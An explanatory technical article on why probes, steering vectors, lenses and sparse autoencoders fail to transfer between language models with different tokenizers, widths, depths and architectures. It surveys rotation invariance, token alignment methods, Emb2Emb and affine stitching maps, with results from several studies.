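# How Differences in Tokenizer, Width, Depth and Architecture Limit the Transfer of Interpretability Tools Between Language Models

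## What is carried between models and what has to match

Many tools for studying what happens inside a language model work directly on the model's internal numbers, which ties each tool to the model it was built for. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a detector that warns when a model is about to answer incorrectly and a vector that suppresses refusals. Neither works directly on a successor or competitor of the original model, so researchers must rebuild it or find a way to transfer it.

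### Inside a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts each vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

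A model's width, also called its hidden dimension, is the number of entries in its residual-stream vector. Its depth is the number of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 produces 3,200 activations for a text of 100 tokens, each with 4,096 entries.

### The tools

A probe takes an activation and outputs a score for some property, such as whether a statement is true. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each entry of the activation by a learned weight, then sum the products and a constant.

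A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. One common way to compute one is to take the mean activation over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the mean over examples that do not (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*).

A lens converts an activation from an intermediate layer into a next-token prediction. The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation step and unembedding, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), trained separately for each layer so that the lens's prediction resembles the model's final one.

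A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, give the two steps for an activation x:

f = σ(x W_e + b_e)

x̂ = f W_d + b_d

The encoder matrix W_e and the function σ produce a list f of strengths, nearly all of them zero. The rows of the decoder matrix W_d form the dictionary. Each row is a direction, called a feature, that ideally stands for one recognisable concept. The output x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant.

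At a width of 4,096, a linear probe consists of 4,097 numbers and a steering vector of 4,096. The tuned lens has about 16.8 million for each layer, and an SAE with 32,768 features has about 268 million in its two matrices. The logit lens has no trained numbers of its own but uses the unembedding of a particular model. In every case, the numbers are tied to the coordinates of one model. For example, the 17th weight of a probe is meaningful only because it multiplies the 17th entry of that model's activation.

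### Why equal width is not enough

The same probe can be multiplied with the activations of any two models of the same width, but the result may not be meaningful for both. Suppose model A has width 2, and model B is the same model with its activation space rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and its weights adjusted to compensate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for a French sentence | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
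| Activation for an English sentence | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Probe weights that detect French | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Steering vector from English to French | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |

Suppose the probe subtracts 2 from its weighted sum and reports French when the result is positive. In model A, the French sentence scores 4 − 2 = 2 and the English one scores 0 − 2 = −2. With the same weights in model B, both sentences score −1 − 2 = −3, so the probe labels both English. Model B still represents the two sentences differently, since their activations are still 4 units apart and the weights (0, 1) separate them perfectly.

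The copied steering vector fails in a different way. Adding it to the English activation in model B gives (−1, 0) + (4, 0) = (3, 0), which is far from the French point (−1, 4). In model A's coordinates, (3, 0) is (0, −3). The first entry, which carries the language, is still 0, and the second, whatever it stands for, has gone from 1 to −3.

The same change is possible in real models because every layer connects to the stream through a matrix. Let h be the activation, written as a row, W the next layer's input matrix and Q the rotation. If h becomes hQ and W becomes QᵀW, the layer receives (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, the same as before. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this cancellation numerically to about 14 decimal places, and shows that rotating the activations without changing the weights to match alters the model's output.

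Normalisation is the one possible obstacle, because it sits between the stream and the matrices. A widely used version called RMSNorm divides a vector by its overall size. A rotation doesn't change that size, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this fact to prove that any orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) of the signal between blocks leaves the network's output unchanged. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which depends on the axes, but engineers can convert a LayerNorm network into an RMSNorm one.

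In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model. The loss was about 3.02 before the change and rose by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

The main qualification, from the same study, is that large values concentrate in a few coordinates, whereas they would spread evenly if the model had no preference among coordinates. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. Elhage et al. tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates weight by weight and so treats the axes as special. The preference seems to be a side effect, since models trained with fixed random rotations built into them learned just as well. *Geometric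 and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise describes a stream with no preferred rotation before training and some distinctive axes after it. None of this helps with copying, though, because two models that both have a few unusual coordinates don't necessarily have the same content at the same coordinate.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open transformer, that share a tokenizer, width (512), depth and architecture and differ only in the random seed used in training. It applied an SAE trained on one copy to the others and measured the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The mean FVE was negative from the third of the six layers onward. Applying one rotation per pair of models and layer, fitted on a single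 batch of activations, raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were about as far from no rotation as random ones would be (31.99, compared with 32.00 expected by chance).

A model's representations change even within a single training run. McCann trained an SAE on an early checkpoint of a Pythia model, where it explained 0.91 of the variance. On the final checkpoint, the same SAE's explained variance was −0.86, or 0.73 after a fitted rotation.

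Steering vectors copied unchanged between the Pythia models transferred no better. Three of them, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, disturbed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from. These larger shifts are not evidence of successful transfer, because the measure records how far the predictions moved, not whether they moved in the intended direction. One of three vectors did transfer cleanly between copies of a much smaller two-layer model that all shared the same frozen input and output matrices. That vector lay along a direction fixed by the shared output matrix.

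A rotation does not fully explain the differences between models even here. After the correction, the strengths of individual SAE features in two Pythia models still correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, so a good reconstruction does not guarantee that each feature keeps its meaning. McCann also found that SAEs trained separately on each copy had closely matching dictionary directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 at the intermediate layers, which should not happen if the rotations are random. Perhaps the SAEs began training from the same starting values and moved little. Despite the match, the SAEs were not interchangeable.

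### Attention and recurrence

All the layers discussed so far have been transformer layers. Their distinctive part is attention, which lets the model use relevant information from any earlier token when processing the current one. To do this, the model stores vectors for every earlier token, so the amount it stores grows with the length of the text.

A recurrent or state-space layer keeps a fixed-size memory instead, the recurrent state, and updates it at each token:

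s_t = A_t s_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, s_t is the state and y_t is the output. A_t determines how much of the old state survives, B_t what enters from the current token, and C_t what the layer reads out. In Mamba, a state-space model that Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced, all three depend on the current input, so the model can keep one token and ignore the next. They work out a simple case in which the state is a single number per channel:

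s_t = (1 − g_t) s_(t-1) + g_t x_t

The gate g_t lies between 0 and 1. With an old state of 2, an input of 6 and a gate of 0.25, the new state is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. A gate near 0 leaves the old state nearly unchanged, and a gate near 1 replaces nearly all of it with the input.

Both kinds of model usually keep a residual stream. Gu and Dao stack their blocks with normalisation and residual connections, much as a transformer does, so a probe, a steering vector, a lens or an SAE has an obvious place to attach. Tools that examine which earlier tokens a layer attends to have nowhere to attach in a purely recurrent model. The recurrent state has no direct counterpart in a transformer. It holds several numbers for each channel of the layer, and a change made to it at one token carries forward to later tokens for as long as A_t preserves it. A tool built only on the residual stream does not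 read the state directly. Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent, state-space or linear-attention layers, so what a tool can attach to varies from layer to layer.

### Four mismatches in three models

The figures below for Llama 3.1 8B come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and those for Qwen3-8B come from the configuration file that Qwen publishes with the model. Mamba-2.8b is the largest Mamba language model that Gu and Dao evaluated.

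| Model | Vocabulary size | Width | Layers | Layer type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 4,096 | 32 | Attention |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 4,096 | 36 | Attention |
| Mamba-2.8b | 50,277 | 2,560 | 64 | State-space |

The three vocabularies differ, so the tokenizers can split the same sentence in different places. Llama's twelfth token may end in the middle of a word that Qwen3 has already finished by its twelfth, in which case the activations at that position are computed from different stretches of text. Comparing activations therefore requires aligned positions, where a token ends at the same character in both models. A lens is also difficult to transfer because it outputs a score for each token in one model's vocabulary.

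Width is the most obvious mismatch. A probe with 4,096 weights cannot be applied to a Mamba activation with 2,560 entries, and the software stops with an error. The same probe produces no error when moved between Llama and Qwen3 models that share its width, which is arguably worse, because the user gets a number and no warning that the two models' coordinates are unrelated.

When two models differ in depth, their layers have to be matched. A common first guess is to match them by relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 in Llama, layer 18 in Qwen3 and layer 32 in Mamba are all at relative depth 0.5. Mamba's layer count is large because Gu and Dao use two Mamba blocks to match the parameter count of one transformer layer. But layers at the same relative depth do not necessarily have the same content, and Sudakov and colleagues treat the depth at which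 content emerges as one of the ways models differ.

The last mismatch is architecture, the difference between attention and a recurrent state. Most pairs of models differ in several of these respects at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a failure. Gu and Dao trained Mamba-2.8b with the same tokenizer as the Pythia transformers, on the same text and for the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Comparing Mamba with a Pythia model of similar size therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture.

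### Tool transfer and method transfer

Researchers have tried to work around these mismatches in two ways. In tool transfer, they move a finished probe, vector or dictionary from a source model to a target model, as Chen and colleagues do with affine maps between residual streams. In method transfer, they reuse only the procedure, collecting new activations from the target model and rebuilding the tool from scratch. Paulo and colleagues did this when they applied three transformer methods to the recurrent architectures Mamba and RWKV.

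A training recipe can work on two models even when a tool trained on one fails on the other. The SAE recipe worked on all nine of McCann's Pythia models, but a finished SAE moved unchanged from one to another did worse than guessing the average. So if a probe trained afresh on Mamba performs well, that is good evidence that Mamba holds the information in a form a simple classifier can read, but it does not show whether Mamba's direction for that property corresponds to any direction in Llama.

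A claim that a method transfers should include a comparison with the same recipe on a transformer of similar size, preferably one trained on the same data. Otherwise, a weak result might only reflect a weaker model. A claim that a tool transfers requires more evidence. On texts not used to fit the map, the transferred tool should perform nearly as well as one built on the target model and clearly better than a random direction or an unmapped copy.

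A mapped activation can resemble the target model's own activations without being usable by that model. A popular measure of resemblance, recall at 1 (R@1), is how often a mapped activation's nearest neighbour in the target model comes from the same text. A map can score well by getting the general topic right while losing the small component that a probe reads or that the target's later layers depend on. To find out whether the target can use a mapped activation, researchers have to insert it into the running model and check the output. One way is stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a learned map.

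## How text is aligned when two models use different tokenizers

Researchers usually fit a map between two models by example. They run the same text through both, pair each source activation x_i with a target activation y_i, and choose the matrix A and constant vector b that make this total error as small as possible:

Σ_i ‖A x_i + b − y_i‖²

The formula does not check that x_i and y_i correspond. If the pairs are unrelated, the fit still runs without an error, but the best solution ignores x_i and always predicts the average target activation, so the map is useless. If the pairing is only partly wrong, the map is less accurate but still partly works, which makes the problem harder to notice.

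When two models share a tokenizer, as Mamba-2.8b and the Pythia models do, their activations can be paired by position, the tenth in one model with the tenth in the other. When the tokenizers differ, the positions stop matching once they split the text differently. If one tokenizer has a single token for "1989" and another splits it into "198" and "9", the text that follows starts one position later in the second model.

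| Position | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | In |
| 2 | 1989 | 198 |
| 3 | the | 9 |
| 4 | wall | the |
| 5 | fell | wall |
| 6 | | fell |

Pairing by position is correct only in the first row. The extra split shifts every later token, so nearly all the pairs in a long document would be wrong.

### Matching windows of text

One remedy is to compare the text itself instead of counting tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this to train one dictionary of features on two models at once. Their algorithm keeps a pointer in each token sequence and compares decoded text, meaning the characters that the tokens stand for. On the example above, it works as follows:

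1. Skip any token without content, such as whitespace or a special marker.
2. Compare the current tokens. "1989" and "198" do not match.
3. Add the next token to the window with the shorter text. Model B's window is now "198" plus "9".
4. Compare again. Both windows decode to "1989", so both close.
5. Keep the activation at the last token of each window, which is "1989" in model A and "9" in model B. Drop the activation at "198".
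6. Move both pointers past the windows and continue with "the".

The greedy algorithm closes a window at the first match and never goes back. If neither window can grow and the texts still differ, it stops and returns the pairs it already has, leaving the rest of the text unused.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the alignment method on 1,000 texts from a mix of web pages and chat logs. It reached the end of 992 texts for the pair Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B.

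*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the algorithm to align the tokenizers of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 at once, to train an SAE that all four models share. At each step, the algorithm extends the window with the shortest text, until all four windows contain the same text. It ignores differences in case, spacing and Unicode form, and stops if a window exceeds 16 tokens in any model. On English educational web pages, 11,496 of 11,505 chunks of text aligned to the end.

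Most of this success comes from easy cases. In 93.0% of the 4 million windows, all four tokenizers produced the same single token, and the average window was 1.05 to 1.08 tokens long, depending on the model. The aligned positions made up 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. The rest were mainly the earlier tokens of longer windows, plus whitespace and special markers. The nine failed chunks accounted for only 0.05% of the tokens.

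Some aligned positions still give poor pairs of activations. Qwen3-8B produces some activations up to ten times the typical size, especially at the first token of a text. A few such outliers can dominate a squared error, so Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded any activation more than twice the median size in its batch.

### Code, numbers and other languages

The failures are rare and concentrated in certain kinds of text. Of the eight texts that failed for Llama and Qwen3, seven were chats and six contained special characters, such as curly quotation marks, logical arrows and box-drawing characters. Three contained code and two were in Korean. The nine texts that failed for the other pair of models were similar. Eight contained special characters and four contained emojis.

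Seven of SharedSAE's nine failures were in windows containing non-Latin scripts: five Khmer phrases, a Hebrew word and a Lao name. Some tokenizers break rare characters into bytes, so a token can end in the middle of a character. The partial character decodes to a placeholder symbol, which matches nothing in the other models. A run of such characters passes the 16-token limit before the texts agree. The other two failures were 17-digit runs in document identifiers, which Ognev and colleagues say exceeded the limit because Qwen3 and Gemma 3 use one token per digit. Digit runs such as ISBNs and timestamps also caused most of the near misses, accounting for 136 of the 168 windows that reached eight tokens in some model.

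These cases all seem to involve text that has no entry of its own in a tokenizer's vocabulary. The tokenizer splits such text into small pieces, and the pieces differ from one tokenizer to another.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that alignment failures do little harm, because the same features also appear in similar text that does align. That is plausible for a feature such as refusing a request, which occurs in thousands of ordinary English chats, but less convincing for a feature specific to Khmer. The Khmer in SharedSAE's data was also limited to stray phrases in an English corpus, and alignment would presumably fail far more often in a Khmer corpus.

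Even well-supported languages are split into more tokens per word than English, which leaves more places where a second tokenizer could split the text differently. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl, 2025) reports that one token of Gemma 3's tokenizer covers an average of 4.32 characters in English, 3.97 in German, 2.98 in Swahili and 2.85 in Arabic. The average for Japanese is 1.68, but a Japanese character carries more information than a letter does.

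The evidence on code is limited. Three of the eight failures involved code, but the failure rate for code can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 1,000 texts contained it. Skipping whitespace may also matter more for code, because indentation has meaning in languages such as Python, and activations at whitespace-only tokens are not paired.

### Other ways to choose positions

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, align text without windows. To build the Universal Activation Bus, a common activation format for several models, they choose candidate places in the raw text and keep only those where a token ends in all four of their source models' tokenizers. They then pair the activations at those places, where every model has processed exactly the same text.

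These shared endpoints are common, at least in a corpus that is 84% web text with some instructions, code and mathematics. Kim and colleagues took the endpoints that four tokenizers shared and measured what percentage were also token boundaries for another tokenizer. Across six models, the percentage ranged from 99.83% to 100%.

This method and window matching draw on nearly the same positions and differ mainly in how many they keep. A language model of this kind computes each activation from the current and earlier tokens only, so the end of a closed window is also the end of a shared prefix. Kim and colleagues kept about 12 positions per document, whereas SharedSAE's aligner kept about 348 per chunk. Keeping fewer discards a lot of data, but the loss may be modest because activations from the same document tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues attached a new model to their format,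 R@1 rose from about 89% with 3,000 matched positions to 99.6% with 10,000, and then stopped improving.

Character-offset segmentation uses the start and end positions of each token in the original text to find where both tokenizers have a token boundary, and cuts the text at each of those points. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl developed it for replacing a model's tokenizer. In their example, the old tokenizer splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula", and the new one splits it into "form" and "ula". Matching whole words would group all three old tokens with both new ones, while matching offsets pairs "for" and "m" with "form", and "ula" with "ula".

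Window matching would find the same two pairs here. Using offsets avoids comparing decoded text, so a token containing half a Khmer character should not cause a mismatch. A valid segmentation also always exists, although in the worst case it is one segment covering the entire text. Where window matching would stop and drop the remaining text, the offset method produces a long segment and keeps one activation to represent all of it.

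The simplest option is to use only the final token of each prompt. Both models have then processed the whole prompt, so this method needs no alignment algorithm. However, each prompt gives only one pair of activations. Collecting 10,000 pairs therefore takes 10,000 prompts, compared with about 29 chunks at SharedSAE's rate, although the separate prompts would be more varied. The pairs would also be unrepresentative, because many prompts end with a full stop, a question mark or, in a chat model, a formatting marker. A map fitted only to final-token activations might do poorly in the middle of a sentence, which matters for a tool that has to run on every token.

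### Whether the last token can represent its window

Window matching and offsets both use the activation at the last token to represent the whole window. In the example, model B's activation at "9" represents the year 1989. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the last activation captures the whole window, but they do not present this as a finding. Attention allows the model to bring information from "198" into the activation at "9", but does not guarantee that it will.

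There are two reasons to expect this to work. By the end of the window, both models have processed the same characters, so they have the same information available. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl add that each model predicts the following text from the last token, and that this text begins at the same character for both. An activation that had lost the "198" would therefore lead to poor predictions.

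SharedSAE provides only weak evidence that the last token summarizes a multi-token window well. Its single dictionary reconstructs all four models' activations nearly as well as separate dictionaries do, but only 7% of its windows contain more than one token in any model, so poor summaries would barely change the averages. Reporting the results for multi-token windows separately would test this directly.

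Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl's own experiment relies more heavily on the assumption. They gave Gemma 3 12B a tokenizer with over 80,000 new tokens, which raised the average length of a Ukrainian token from 2.98 to 4.44 characters, so a new token often replaced several old ones. They froze the model and trained only the new tokens' input vectors, so that the attention output at the last token of each segment matched the original model's output at the same place. The model's average score fell from 78.2% to 77.3% on two Ukrainian multiple-choice tests, and from 12.7 to 11.8 on translation and summarisation. Matching at last tokens was evidently enough to recover most of the model's ability.

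This comparison is limited evidence for mapping between two finished models, because both sides are the same model and training pushed the last tokens into agreement. A map between finished models depends on agreement that already exists. The method also recovered less in other settings. For the smaller Gemma 3 4B, average multiple-choice accuracy across Arabic, German, Japanese and Swahili fell from 58.3% to 55.2%, and the average score on generated text fell from 10.8 to 6.1.

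The choice of layer also matters. In a test with Gemma 3 4B and Ukrainian, matching the output of the third layer gave 37% on a reading-comprehension test, and matching the fifth gave 60%. The gains levelled off at about a third of the model's depth. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl connect this to earlier findings that models assemble word pieces into whole words in their early and middle layers. The result doesn't prove that explanation, because a deeper target may simply give a better training signal. Still, last-token pairs are probably least reliable in the first few layers, where the activation at "9" represents little more than the digit itself.

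An alternative is to average over the window. *TITOK* (Jung and Kim, 2025) does this when transferring information about which tokens are worth training on. It averages the source values when several source tokens correspond to one target token, and when one source token corresponds to several target tokens, it copies the value to each. Averaging works for a score attached to a token, but it is less clearly an improvement for activations, because the average would include the activation at "198", which the model computed before it had processed the whole year.

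In a recurrent model, the assumption depends on the state instead of attention. If the one-number state from the previous section has a gate of 0.5 at every token, then after the single token "1989" it is half old content and half "1989". After "198" and "9", it is a quarter old content, a quarter "198" and half "9". Splitting the number thus leaves less of the earlier text in the state, and less of "198" than of "9". Attention has no built-in fading and can give "198" as much weight as needed. Mamba's gates depend on the input, so training can compensate, for example by learning a small gate for the second token of a split number.

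The closest available test used Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, a form of recurrence. Ognev and colleagues attached it to their finished dictionary using positions aligned in the same way. The reconstructions explained 0.78 of the variance in its activations, about 97% of what an SAE trained only on Qwen3.5 achieved. So using aligned last tokens does not cause serious problems in a partly recurrent model, at least on average. But every fourth block still has ordinary attention, which could carry information from a window's earlier tokens to its last, and most windows again contain a single token. The result is therefore weak evidence about a purely recurrent model such as Mamba.

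### When the output is a list of tokens

Aligning positions is enough for a probe or an SAE, because neither uses the vocabulary. A lens outputs probabilities over its model's vocabulary, so even at an aligned position, two models' lenses give probabilities over different lists of tokens.

Comparing only the tokens that both vocabularies contain can mislead, because the same string can stand for different events in the two models. Suppose model A gives "1989" a probability of 0.6, while model B gives "198" a probability of 0.7 and, after "198", gives "9" a probability of 0.9. Model B's probability for the year is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the models nearly agree. But a lens reads one position at a time, and at this position model B's lens shows only "198" at 0.7, a figure that also covers 1984 and 1986. Model A may well have a "198" token too, with a probability near zero, because A would use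 it only for the number 198 itself.

One workaround is to move each token's probability to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. Jung and Kim use such a method as a baseline and give the example of matching "immediately" with "immediate". This works reasonably well for word endings but poorly for numbers, since "1989" and "1988" differ by only one character.

### Emb2Emb

A shared vocabulary can also help with transfer. When two models have the same tokens, each token provides a pair of vectors, one from each model, without running any text. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) uses these pairs to move steering vectors between models of different widths.

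Emb2Emb relies on the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector per token. A model scores a token by multiplying the final activation by that token's vector, so adding the vector for "wait" to the final activation makes "wait" more likely. Because each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, a vector added at an earlier layer can still influence the final activation.

Lee and colleagues first checked whether token vectors are arranged similarly in different models. For 20,000 tokens, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair within each model, then correlated these similarities across models. The correlations were high for most pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, so tokens that are close together in a small model are usually close together in a large one. The correlations were low for Gemma 2, for reasons they could not determine. In the larger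 Llama 3 models, which use separate matrices for input and output, only the output vectors (unembeddings) matched well, which is why the method uses them.

The transfer has three steps. Let u_i and w_i be the unembedding vectors of token i in the source and target models.

1. Sample 100,000 tokens and find the matrix A that minimises Σ_i ‖A u_i − w_i‖².
2. Multiply the source model's steering vector v by A.
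3. Run the target model and add αAv to its activations at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength.

A maps the 3B Llama model's 3,072 entries to the 8B model's 4,096. Each output has 3,072 unknown weights, and 100,000 tokens are more than enough to determine them.

Lee and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 3, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. They asked questions with two possible answers and measured how α changed the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. Vectors from the 1B and 3B models usually steered the 8B model much as its own vectors did. In GPT-2, they subtracted a toxicity vector while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to produce toxic text. Vectors from other sizes of GPT-2 mostly reduced toxicity about as much as the model's own.

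The vectors also seem to keep their meaning when mapped between models. The vector for preferring immediate rewards, taken from layer 14 of the 8B model and mapped to the 3B model, lies close to the tokens "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate". The reversed vector from layer 26 lies close to "Wait" and "waiting".

This is better evidence than a similarity score, because it measures what the target model does. The experiments rightly compare each transferred vector with the target's own, but they don't compare it with a random direction of the same size. The explanation through unembeddings also suggests that A could distort the direction for a behaviour that has little to do with particular words, because the token vectors may barely constrain that direction.

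LM-Steer, introduced in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023), is a forerunner of this use of word vectors. It changes the output word vectors rather than the activations, replacing each vector e with e + εWe, where W is a trained square matrix and ε sets the strength and direction of the change. In the smallest GPT-2, this reduced the average maximum toxicity of the output from 0.53 to 0.30. Han and colleagues state that a trained steer can be moved to a model of another size by direct calculation, without further training. W takes in a word vector and produces another, so moving it requires converting between the models at both its input and its output, whereas a steering vector needs only one conversion.

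Emb2Emb is limited mainly by its need for common tokens. Lee and colleagues tested it only within families whose models share a tokenizer. Between families, one could fit A on the strings that both vocabularies contain, if there were enough of them. With fewer than 3,072 common tokens, infinitely many matrices would fit the 3B model's vectors perfectly, and most would be wrong for vectors not used in the fit. Some common tokens, such as "198", would be misleading, and others carry no information. Lee and colleagues found tokens whose surroundings in two models had nothing in common, probably because they rarely occur in the training data and still have their random starting values.

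One of Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl's baselines, an older method called FOCUS, builds each new token's vector as a weighted average of the vectors of tokens that the old and new tokenizers share. With those vectors and no further training, Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 78.2% to 43.0% on the Ukrainian multiple-choice tests and from 12.7 to 2.1 on generated text. This is a harder task than moving one steering vector, because the whole model has to run on the new vectors. Still, the drop suggests that relationships among shared tokens are a weak guide to the rest of the vocabulary, and that Emb2Emb's success within families may not carry over to models with different tokenizers.

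## How activations are mapped between different widths

Once researchers have paired two models' activations, they can fit a map between them. For McCann's nine Pythia copies, a rotation removed most of the mismatch, but a rotation is a square matrix, so it only works between models of equal width. Mapping from width 512 to width 768 requires a rectangular matrix, with 512 rows and 768 columns, which turns a list of 512 numbers into a list of 768.

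Nothing guarantees that a good map of this kind exists. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer a reason why it might. They suppose that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer each hold a compressed version of one larger shared space. Let u be the shared vector for some text, and let S and T be the matrices that compress it into the source and target activations. Leaving out constants:

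h_S = u S

h_T = u T ≈ h_S S⁺ T

S⁺, the pseudo-inverse of S, is the matrix that comes closest to undoing the compression. It cannot restore anything that S discarded, so the map is exact only if the source model keeps everything that the target model keeps. That is unlikely when the source is narrower, and Bello and colleagues claim only an approximate map.

Their evidence is suggestive. When they carried a steering vector for dogs from a 2B Gemma model to a 9B one, the larger model continued an unrelated sentence with a dog-catcher, fleas and obedience training. They also report that the two models' SAE dictionaries are close to linear transformations of each other. But this comparison pairs features by index number, and there is no obvious reason why separately trained SAEs would have their features in the same order.

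### A map in each direction

Chen and colleagues fit two affine maps at once, one up from the narrower model A to the wider model B and one down:

up(h_A) = h_A P_up + b_up

down(h_B) = h_B P_down + b_down

For Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, P_up is 512 by 768 and P_down is 768 by 512. The training loss has four terms, where err is the mean squared difference between two vectors:

L = err(up(h_A), h_B) + err(down(h_B), h_A) + α err(down(up(h_A)), h_A) + α err(up(down(h_B)), h_B)

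The terms in the first line train each map to produce an output close to the other model's real activation. The two terms with α are an inversion penalty, which pushes each map to undo the other, so that an activation mapped to the other model and back returns to where it started. Chen and colleagues set α to 1 after trying several values.

The penalty can make the round trip exact only when it starts from the narrower model. Suppose the up map turns (x, y) into (x, y, x + y), and the down map drops the third entry. Going up and then down returns (x, y) exactly. Going down and then up turns (1, 2, 7) into (1, 2) and then (1, 2, 3), which loses the information in the original third entry.

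Chen and colleagues freeze both language models and train the maps on activations from 180,000 web texts. Training the maps directly on next-token prediction would have taken far more compute, because it requires computing gradients through the later layers of both models. Choosing which layers to match is a separate problem, for which they use a correlation measure.

### What the stitched models predict

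Chen and colleagues tested the maps by stitching the early layers of each model to the late layers of the other. The table gives the next-token loss (lower is better).

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
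| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Stitching the early layers of GPT-2 small to the late layers of GPT-2 medium with an affine map gives a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for small alone and 2.77 for medium alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the stitched model's performance. This is because medium's late layers receive only the information that small's early layers extract from the text. The affine map can rotate, stretch and shift the activations, but it cannot add information that is missing from them.

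The ceiling doesn't explain the other two pairs. The stitched Gemma model has a loss of 3.28, well above both the 9B's 2.36 and the 2B's 2.52. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, is about 27, compared with 12 for the 2B and 11 for the 9B. Stitching downward also does worse than the small model alone in all three pairs, even though a larger model supplies the content. So much of the loss must come from the map itself, or from late layers performing badly on activations slightly different from those they were trained on.

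The round-trip results match the toy example. Mapping activations from small to large and back adds less than 1% to the loss, while mapping them from large to small and back adds 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder

The same two maps can carry a whole SAE from A to B. Take an activation of model B, map it down, apply the SAE trained on A, and map the reconstruction back up:

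x̂ = up(SAE(down(h_B)))

Writing this out with the SAE formula from the first section gives

x̂ = [σ((h_B P_down + b_down) W_e + b_e) W_d + b_d] P_up + b_up

Every step outside σ is affine, so the matrices multiply together and the result is again an SAE, now with model B's width:

W_e′ = P_down W_e

b_e′ = b_down W_e + b_e

W_d′ = W_d P_up

b_d′ = b_d P_up + b_up

The new SAE has as many features as the old one, and its weights come from the old ones by matrix multiplication alone. In the Pythia case, it can read and write at most 512 of model B's 768 independent directions, however many features it has. W_e′ has 768 rows, but every activation passes through a 512-entry vector on its way to the features, so at least 256 independent directions have no effect on any feature. The decoder has the same limit because every row of W_d′ is a 512-entry vector multiplied by P_up.

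Chen and colleagues measured the share of variance each SAE leaves unexplained (1 minus the FVE) and how much next-token loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the real activation.

| Pair | Unexplained, original on small model | Unexplained, transferred to large model | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m to 160m | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
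| Gemma-2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

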